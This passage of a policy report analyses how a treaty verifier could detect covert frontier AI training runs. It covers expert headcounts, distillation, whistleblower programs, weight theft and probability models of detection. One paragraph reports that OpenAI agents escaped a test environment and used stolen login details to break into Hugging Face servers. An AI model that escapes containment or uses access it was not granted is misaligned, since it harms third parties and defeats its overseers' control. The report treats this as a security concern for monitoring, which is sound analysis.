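A verifier also needs to know how many of these people a covert project would have to recruit. Short contributor lists are more informative for this than long ones. A.X K2 has 40 technical contributors. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 core contributors to a model from the South Korean company Upstage. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 for a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Contributor lists don't show how good a model is, and these teams could have relied on colleagues they did not name. But the lists suggest that a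 few dozen people can do most of the technical work on a large language model.

A team of 40 would be 0.8 percent of a community of 5,000 and less than 0.1 percent of a community of 50,000. Even if a verifier knew where 98 percent of the 5,000 were working, the remaining 100 could staff two such teams.

### Where the experts work

Of the 2,708 people in the six lists, 80 percent contributed to models from the American companies OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 20 percent to models from China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Google alone accounts for 42 percent. These shares depend heavily on how broadly each company gives credit. Using DeepSeek's latest list instead of its older one would raise the Chinese share to 27 percent. The lists show who employed the contributors, but not where they lived or studied.

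Counting models instead of people gives a less lopsided picture. When GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the largest models, Epoch AI found that American organizations had developed 43 of 81 large models, Chinese organizations 19, British organizations six, and organizations in other countries ten. The other three were international collaborations. Epoch AI has since listed a model from Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European Union's threshold. The estimate is imprecise, and a large amount of computation does not guarantee a good model, but the listing suggests that an organization far from the usual AI centers could manage a training run of that size.

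High pay helps the richest companies keep their lead in talent. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI also reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

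People change jobs often enough to spread what they know. Five of the 43 contributors to A.X K2 had changed affiliation by the time its report appeared. DeepSeek's V4 report marks ten researchers and engineers as departed, and its next report marks nine others. Fuli Luo, a listed author of DeepSeek-V3, is the corresponding author of Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash. A verifier who had watched only the leading companies of 2024 would have missed the team at Xiaomi.

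Experienced researchers also start companies. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence. The forecasting site FutureSearch could verify only four or five senior researchers there, mostly founders. It expects garden leave to delay many hires at such companies. Garden leave is a paid period of six to 12 months during which someone who has resigned may not join a competitor. FutureSearch is a weak source for exact numbers, but its count shows that outsiders can often follow senior hiring at a company that isn't trying to hide it.

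### How know-how spreads without hiring

A team can avoid much of the work by starting from an open-weight model, a finished model that anyone can download. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei chips. The team changed all of the models' parameters but did not have to repeat DeepSeek's pretraining. A covert project that did the same would need fewer pretraining researchers and far fewer chips, but it might still break the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

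Competitors can also reproduce a method after learning that it works. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. DeepSeek had credited only 199 people on V3, its main model at the time. A fairly small organization therefore came close to the frontier on some tests, though it already had experienced staff and a large cluster.

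Distillation passes on abilities more directly. A developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one on them. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that learned from its answers:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
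| Distilled 7B model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Distilled models may therefore look stronger on a narrow test than they are in general use.

Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens were enough to distill R1, less than a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4.1-Flash. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way. A company that sells access to a model can look for customers who collect answers on this scale, but nobody can monitor a developer that runs an open-weight model on its own chips to collect them.

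Epoch AI judges that distillation can reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A developer usually still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many tasks. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, and also doubts that gossip, published papers and staff moves can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because richer companies learn from everyone else too. This makes chips a better target for a verifier than know-how, which is already widespread.

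### Whether a covert project could find the staff

Hiring can still reveal a project. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies search financial records for signs of hiring and AI chip rentals. A country with no AI industry would have to recruit abroad and compete with very high salaries, which makes it more likely that somebody would notice. A dispersed private group would find recruiting even harder, since it could not offer its members legal protection or steady work.

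A government with its own AI companies could staff a secret project much more easily, because it could ask an existing team to do the work without changing anyone's official employer. Monitoring job changes would not detect this, so the verifier would have to find out what the team was working on. China and the United States both have several companies that could supply such a team, and South Korea has at least two smaller ones.

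A treaty banning frontier research might leave thousands of skilled people looking for work, and a covert project could try to recruit them. But joining would be a crime, and Scher expects most people and companies to obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This guess is not based on data, and a determined state could shield its own staff from punishment.

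Scarce expertise is therefore a real obstacle for newcomers but a weak one for the countries that already lead in AI. A project also needs much less experience to reproduce a year-old model, starting from a published recipe and open weights, than to advance the frontier in secret.

### AI systems as substitutes for experts

AI systems can already do some of the work that these counts assume people will do. DeepSeek's report describes a group of AI agents that build practice tasks for training coding models. One agent checks whether a software project can run automatically and designs a task around it. Another sets up the test environment, and several others attempt the task. An independent agent looks for mistakes and ways to cheat, and a repair agent then fixes any problems. DeepSeek writes that good tasks used to take substantial manual effort and that the model's ability to build them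 is still far from perfect.

In June 2026, Scher wrote that the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers but that people remained important. Scher expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had described AI's help with companies' own research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and it also expected this to change within a few years.

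AI help with research takes computing power. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research than their competitors can. A covert project with few chips would have to divide them between running AI systems that do research and training its model.

If AI takes over routine engineering before it can decide which ideas deserve a large training run, a project that once needed forty people might need only ten experienced researchers. These numbers are illustrative. A covert team could also copy published methods, so it would not need AI that is good at inventing new ones.

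Scher argues that once AI can do most AI research, a secret project will need only computing power. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on a few chips. A verifier could require companies to scan requests to their models for signs of prohibited research, which would be less controversial than watching people. Scher notes that users might disguise their requests, and that scanning covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

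### Restricting and monitoring research

The draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient training, much more capable general-purpose AI, distributed training that could avoid inspection, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medicine or robotics, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

To enforce these rules, each country would keep in contact with researchers in related fields. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment and place auditors in selected organizations. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. There, governments gave scientists a reason to stay visible, which may work better than surveillance alone.

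Scher's later paper lists 28 possible mechanisms. At declared organizations, AI software could review code and report to inspectors only whether it had found prohibited work. Auditors could work on site, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Inspectors could also compare the methods in a large training run with those already known. If a secret team had invented a better method on a small cluster, this check would stop it from doing the full run on a monitored cluster, but not on a large hidden cluster of its own.

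Even identifying the people to monitor would be difficult. DeepSeek's September list includes three names twice, presumably because different people share them, and gives several others mainly as initials. To tell these people apart, the verifier would need home addresses, employment records or official identity numbers, which would make the register much more intrusive than a published list of authors.

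Plan A would make AI research public rather than restrict it, so that each government could see what the other was doing and object to dangerous methods. Researchers could continue to speak freely, but a covert project could use every improvement they published.

### The civil-liberties objection

Tracking researchers would put thousands of people under government supervision because of what they know, though almost none would have done anything wrong. A government could use the same powers against critics, or to stop research it disliked for other reasons. Scher acknowledges that the possible results include political repression, excessive surveillance and leaks of private information.

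Restrictions on publishing also raise a free speech problem. American law automatically treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret, even when a private person produces it. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could decide. AI researchers have long published their methods, so similar rules for AI would affect much ordinary scientific work.

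Mistakes would be common even if the authorities acted in good faith. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 monitored researchers had joined a covert project, and that a screening test identified 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 18 members of the project and about 1,000 innocent researchers. Scher lists lie detectors as a possible method but notes that scientists have not found them reliable for screening. Scher says even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but in this example nearly everyone investigated would be innocent.

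Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous to liberty. They expect a company could otherwise build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument will persuade only those who think such an outcome is likely, and it does not make the monitoring powers themselves safer. They also reply that governments could define the powers narrowly, share control of them between countries and report publicly on their use. A researcher's own government could also supervise interviews to prevent misconduct.

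Monitoring organizations instead of individuals would also reduce the intrusion. Automated review of a company's code and training runs affects people only at work and checks directly for the prohibited activity, but it covers only organizations that have declared themselves. A verifier could also limit employment monitoring to the few thousand people who have worked on leading models. This would spare most of the field from monitoring, but it would miss graduates and engineers from related fields, whom a covert project could train.

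## Insiders as informants and as a source of leaks

A verifier does not have to track every AI expert if some insiders in a covert project are willing to report it. Informants can reveal a site that satellites and power meters would miss. But insiders can also leak a finished model or its training methods, and whoever receives them may then need far fewer of the chips and experts that the verifier is looking for.

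### Who would know enough to report

People in different jobs would notice different signs of a covert run:

| Job | What they could report | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | The model's size, data and purpose | Whether the run has been declared |
| Systems engineers | How many chips are working on a job, and for how long | What the model is for |
| Data center technicians | The number and type of machines | Whether the machines are training or doing inference |
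| Electricians and builders | The location, power supply and cooling | What the machines will do |
| Suppliers' staff | Who bought the equipment and where it went | The final owner, if someone resold it |
| Finance and legal staff | Payments, contracts and official declarations | The technical details |

An informant can be useful without knowing about the whole project. If an electrician reports a 10-megawatt connection to a building registered as a warehouse, inspectors have an address to visit. But the electrician has to realize that the connection is worth reporting, and managers can make this less likely by telling each team only what it needs to know for its own work.

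Keeping insiders from seeing the whole of a project seems to be an effective way to prevent reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 percent worked for the organization they reported, and at least 90 percent understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. The sample includes only people who drew attention to a problem, so it leaves out anyone who reported a fragment that nobody followed up.

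A simple formula shows why the number of people who understand the project matters. If n people know enough to report it and each has an independent chance p of doing so, then:

chance that at least one person reports = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 300 insiders, about as many people as OpenAI credited for GPT-4, has a 1 percent chance of informing or leaking, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. With 40 insiders it is 33 percent. If fear or loyalty reduces each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the figures fall to 26 and 4 percent. These probabilities are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that insiders decide independently, which is unrealistic because managers choose them for their loyalty and they face the same threats.

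### How a whistleblower program would work

A whistleblower program is an office that receives tips, investigates them and offers informants protection, money or both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, runs one of the best known. According to Beri and Baker, it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty that results from their tip. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI unless the penalties are very high, because an informant might be giving up an unusually well-paid career. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, for example, is $1 million per violation, so a reward at the SEC's rates would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns in a year. The reward also has to stay below the penalty, or an informant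 and a company could agree to break the law and share the profit.

Money was a motive for only eight of the 30 whistleblowers, while at least 26 had moral reasons. But only four had used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample is poor evidence that rewards don't work. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found that rewards make people more likely to report. The experiments gave mixed results on whether money weakens people's moral motives.

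Fear is a serious obstacle to reporting. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Half first reported the problem inside their organization, although at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. In a covert project, an internal complaint would warn the managers and give them time to silence the whistleblower. An AI whistleblower office would therefore have to make itself known to staff in advance and accept anonymous tips, both of which Beri and Baker recommend.

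The office would also need enough staff to recognize a good tip. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each.

Timing may be a greater weakness for AI. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the 19 continuing cases with a known end date. A developer with enough chips can finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. A late report could still lead to punishment, but by then the developer would have a model it could copy and hide.

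### Interviews by inspectors

Inspectors can approach staff themselves rather than wait for a whistleblower to come forward. They could choose people from a site's personnel records, question them separately, and compare their answers with one another and with the operator's records. For example, they could ask several technicians when a group of machines was out of service. If the technicians remember the machines running during a month when the operator's log lists them as idle, the inspectors know which records to check.

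Interviews work best at declared sites, because inspectors have no personnel list from which to choose interviewees at a hidden site. They could still ask staff at declared sites about colleagues who had left suddenly or equipment that had been moved elsewhere.

Experts disagree about how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues say both are relatively simple and have precedents, but call their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

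### Protecting informants from their own government

A company can dismiss an informant or sue for breach of contract, but a hostile state can imprison the informant and threaten relatives. Baker and colleagues treat state suppression as a problem that an international program has to solve. They favor narrow, nonpublic reports, so that the informant can tell the verifier about a violation without revealing everything else to the press. This reduces the damage to legitimate secrets and gives the state less reason to punish the informant, but the verifier still has to keep the informant's identity secret.

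Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, strong cybersecurity at the whistleblower office, and witness protection for people facing violence. They also suggest that the United States give foreign informants S visas, which are meant for people who help law enforcement. Inspectors could help protect informants by interviewing everybody at a site, or a random sample, so that a private conversation would not mark anyone as an informant. This would not protect someone whose information could have come from only two or three people.

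Iraq is a discouraging precedent. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the council in January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad and that all of them had insisted on speaking at a government office or with an official present.

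Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. But Iraqi scientists' reluctance to cooperate was misleading, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons. A treaty could avoid some of this ambiguity by requiring private interviews and treating any refusal as a violation in itself.

### Two large projects that kept secrets

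The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual counterexample to the common assumption that a project with thousands of workers cannot stay secret. *Manhattan*, the US Army's official history (Jones 1985), puts the project's workforce at about 129,000 at its peak in June 1944, including some 84,500 construction workers. In 1945, *Life* magazine estimated that before the bombing of Hiroshima only a few dozen people had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. If so, less than 1 percent of the workforce could have told anyone what it was for.

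The project remained secret from the American public but not from the Soviet Union. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each gave the Soviets information from the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. American investigators caught neither man during the war. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

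Soviet scientists also had a clue that didn't come from spies. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. A verifier could check whether AI researchers have similarly stopped publishing, although many companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

The cases of Fuchs and Hall show that a rival's intelligence service can get into a very well-guarded project, which is encouraging for a verifier. But no German agent is known to have reached the same secrets, although Germany was at war with the United States and had its own nuclear research. The Soviet Union benefited from volunteers who sympathized with its politics, and a verifier could not count on finding such people in every country.

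The Soviet biological weapons program violated a treaty and stayed secret for longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people.

Western governments had some reason for suspicion. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the decisive evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and his information helped the United States and Britain press for visits to several sites in 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account.

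Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, operated for about 15 years before an insider exposed it from abroad, even though tens of thousands of people worked in it. Modern informants could send a message without leaving the country, and a verifier with inspectors could act on it sooner. But a frontier AI project might need only a few dozen specialists for less than a year, so there would be fewer potential defectors and less time for one of them to leave.

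### What the law protects now

The United States has many whistleblower laws, but each covers particular people or subjects. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congress protected federal employees in 1989 and has since put similar provisions in more than fifty other statutes, some of which cover private companies. Some of the statutes let a whistleblower sue over retaliation, and others also offer a reward.

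California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who has reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

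These provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They leave out most engineers and technicians, as well as electricians and suppliers' staff. An engineer who discovered an unreported run could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations to the government. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward.

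The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. The European Commission has accepted anonymous reports through a dedicated online channel since November 2025.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other procedures have failed, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half of the signers were anonymous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later set out the choices for lawmakers, including whom to protect and whether reports should go to a company's board or to the government. California's SB 53 provides narrower protection than the signers requested, since it does not cover disclosures to the public.

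Companies also have their own reporting procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety framework at 25 percent for encouraging staff to speak up. The framework refers employees to a policy for raising concerns but does not itself guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about the reason.

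OpenAI says it fired three AI safety researchers over a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company wrote that a thorough investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published on October 8. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a security incident, and Korbak wrote that talking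 to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers fear that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI has not publicly specified what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. The case still matters for monitoring because outside evaluators and verifiers both need candid answers from a company's staff. If employees cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, many will say as little as possible. California's law may not help them, because the recipients it lists do not include private evaluators such as METR.

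### What stolen weights and methods are worth

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are usually its developer's most valuable secret. Someone who steals them gets the trained model without having to buy the hardware or recruit people who can manage the training run. For a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, the hardware would be about 16,000 H100s, costing roughly $400 million.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in a little over two hours. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold and run the model, and even the draft treaty would not require anyone to register a cluster that small. Serving millions of users or training the model much further would take many more chips, but someone planning a cyberattack might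 not need to do either.

Stolen methods are less immediately useful because the thief still has to train a model, but they can greatly reduce the amount of training needed. If a developer is a year ahead of published research and methods improve threefold each year, a thief who obtained all its methods could reach the same capability with about 5,300 chips instead of 16,000. A verifier who estimated the necessary cluster size from published work would then be looking for sites three times too large.

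Preventing theft is therefore part of monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center, which the verifier would watch closely. They list protection against theft among the measures that governments need to start developing early.

### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft by an insider involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its network equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

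Prosecutors accused Ding of taking material close to what a systems engineer would know, not a finished model. That expertise is some of the hardest for a new project to acquire. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models. In an application to a Chinese government talent program, quoted by the Justice Department, he wrote that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

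In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was not enough evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood.

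On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The maximum was ten years for each count. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

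The Ding case shows that an employee could copy confidential files for a year and remain at the company for months afterward. It is weaker evidence that such files let a rival catch up. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A well-organized intelligence service would presumably make better use of the material.

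In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied trade secrets about its Grok models while preparing to move to OpenAI, an American competitor. The case does not involve a foreign government, but a company that lost its methods this way would also lose control over who could train a similar model.

### How well AI companies guard against insiders

Published assessments suggest that AI companies would struggle to stop a capable intelligence service from recruiting or exploiting their staff. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND identify 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing or threatening employees and getting an agent hired. They recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and setting up programs to detect insider threats.

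A 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, was more alarming. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Gladstone's researchers visited a data center with former special forces personnel and interviewed officials, operators and company insiders. They heard of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a major American company's AI data center. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could let attackers steal weights. Someone had reported one on the company's internal messaging system, but it remained unfixed for months.

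Gladstone concluded that security had improved somewhat but was still completely inadequate against a state attacker. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices. The public version of the report omits the technical details and the name of the company that suffered the theft, so outsiders cannot check the most serious claims.

AI agents are now also a security concern inside companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen login details to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Background checks and interviews would not have prevented this, so companies that give agents access to weights or training code have to restrict and monitor the agents as well as their staff.

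### Guarding secrets without silencing staff

Many measures that protect model weights also make it easier to hide a violation. A company can reduce the risk of theft by telling fewer people about a project and watching their communications more closely. A covert project would do the same to prevent anyone from reporting it.

Companies can avoid some of the conflict between preventing leaks and having informants by separating access to a model from knowledge of its training run. Very few employees need to be able to copy the weights, but many can safely know how many chips a run uses and when it began. A verifier could require operators to show staff what they have declared about each site. A technician who knew that a building had been declared as inference-only might then notice training there without having access to the model.

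Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee could therefore report an illegal training run and hand over the evidence needed to investigate it, but could not give the same files to a competitor or publish them.

That protection covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials but does not mention foreign ones. An American engineer who gave a Chinese inspector confidential details of a covert training run might face prosecution for economic espionage. The engineer could safely report to American officials, but if the US government were running the project, those officials would be hiding it. A treaty that relied on informants would have to give them a legal way to contact the other side's inspectors, and each government would have to accept that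 informants might also reveal some of its other secrets.

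## Estimating the chance that a covert run is caught

Chip records, site searches and reports from its own staff could each expose a covert project, but none is certain to. To judge the whole system, a verifier has to combine their chances of detection, allow for the time the checks take, and compare the result with what the project stands to gain. Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, so any worked example has to use illustrative numbers.

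### Combining separate checks

Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of escaping notice in chip records, a 50 percent chance of escaping satellite searches and a 70 percent chance that no insider reports it. If the checks fail independently, then:

chance of escape = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

The verifier would have a 79 percent chance of catching this hypothetical project, although no single check has more than a 50 percent chance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares the combined checks to slices of Swiss cheese, with one slice covering the holes in another.

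The multiplication is wrong if one cause can defeat several checks. A government that hides a training run may control the utilities that supply the power readings, the customs office that records imports and the police whom informants fear. If c is the chance that one such cause defeats every check, then:

chance of escape = c + (1 − c) × product of the separate chances

With c at 25 percent, the chance of escape in the example rises from 21 to 41 percent. A verifier could not work out the overall chance from the three failure rates alone, because they are compatible with any value from zero to 50 percent, depending on how often the checks miss the same projects. At 50 percent, chip records and informants catch no project that the satellites miss.

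Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, and think each could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. The layers rely on different evidence, but some share weaknesses. A state that frightens its engineers undermines both whistleblowing and interviews. Network taps and power sensors would probably both need a secure computing cluster to analyze their data, so a state that compromised the cluster could defeat both.

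The chances of evading each check can also be multiplied together only if a project has to pass every check. If a project has a 5 percent chance of escaping detection at a declared site and a 40 percent chance at a hidden one, better meters at declared sites will not change the 40 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on preventing violations at monitored sites and pay less attention to finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

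### How time changes the odds

A check that works slowly may still catch a long project. If r is the chance of discovery in a year and t is the number of years, then:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − r)^t

A verifier with a 30 percent chance per year of detecting a covert project has a 51 percent chance of catching one that lasts two years, but only about a 13 percent chance if it lasts 4.5 months and 8 percent if it lasts 90 days. To have an 80 percent chance of catching the project, the verifier would need a yearly detection chance of 55 percent for a two-year project and nearly 99 percent for a 4.5-month one.

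A covert project can be detected before its training run starts, because it first has to collect chips and prepare a building. If the preparation takes 18 months and the run takes 90 days, the same 30 percent yearly chance of detection adds up to 46 percent over the whole project, most of it before training starts.

The formula assumes that a project is as likely to be discovered in its second year as in its first. This is optimistic, because a project that survives its first year is more likely to be a well-hidden one. Suppose half of all projects have a 60 percent yearly chance of discovery and the other half will never be found. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30 percent, but the chance within two years is 42 percent instead of the 51 percent the formula gives, and it never exceeds 50 percent however long the projects run.

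*Verification methods for international AI agreements* says that warnings should be reliable and should come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Parshall aims for discovery within two years because chips and methods keep improving, which steadily reduces the value of past covert computation. At the slow rates of progress that Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, computation loses about 60 percent of its value in two years compared with doing the same work later. But a finished model keeps its capabilities, so an old violation may remain dangerous.

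### When the risk outweighs the gain

An evader has a reason to hold back if the expected loss from cheating is larger than the expected gain. Suppose that a project gains something if it escapes, and that if it doesn't, it loses the gain and pays a penalty. If P is the chance of getting caught, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − P) × gain − P × penalty

This is negative when:

P > gain / (gain + penalty)

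If the gain is four times the penalty, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 80 percent.

The condition assumes that the verifier acts early enough to take away the gain. A developer that has copied its finished model to a safe place keeps the gain and faces only the penalty. Deterrence then requires P × penalty to be larger than the gain. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* uses a version of this condition. If the gain is four times the penalty, even certain detection would not be enough. The verifier would have to increase the penalty more than fourfold or stop the run before it finished.

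These conditions are hard to meet for AI because the expected gain could be enormous. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide which country dominates the world might value success far more than it feared any sanctions. If success were certain and worth 40 times the penalty, the verifier would need a 98 percent chance of catching the project to deter it. Doubts about whether the project will work make deterrence easier. If it had only a one in ten chance of working, the expected gain would be four times the penalty, and an 80 percent chance of catching it would be enough.

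False alarms make deterrence harder. The same commenter argues that the threat of detection works only if an alarm means that somebody cheated. If honest operators also risk punishment, they gain less by being honest. For example, if the gain from cheating equals the penalty and a fifth of honest operators are wrongly punished, the chance of catching a cheater needed for deterrence rises from 50 to 60 percent. A government that knows its alarms are unreliable may also hesitate to punish anyone, which reduces the penalty a cheater can expect.

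A related proposal is for rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than its supporters acknowledge, because a state must be able to see what its rival is doing.

### A company, a private group and a state

The table applies the method to three evaders. The company and the state each attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the private group attempts one of 10^25 FLOP. All percentages are illustrative.

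| Evader | Escapes chip records | Escapes site searches | No insider reports it | Overall chance of escape | Cheating pays if the gain is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a monitored country | 30% | 20% | 67% | 4% | 24 times the penalty |
| Dispersed private group | 90% | 74% | 67% | 45% | 1.2 times the penalty |
| State with its own chips and territory | 70% | 60% | 96% | 70% | 0.4 times the penalty |

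The insider figures are based on the earlier example of 40 insiders, each with a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, or 0.1 percent if the state can threaten their families.

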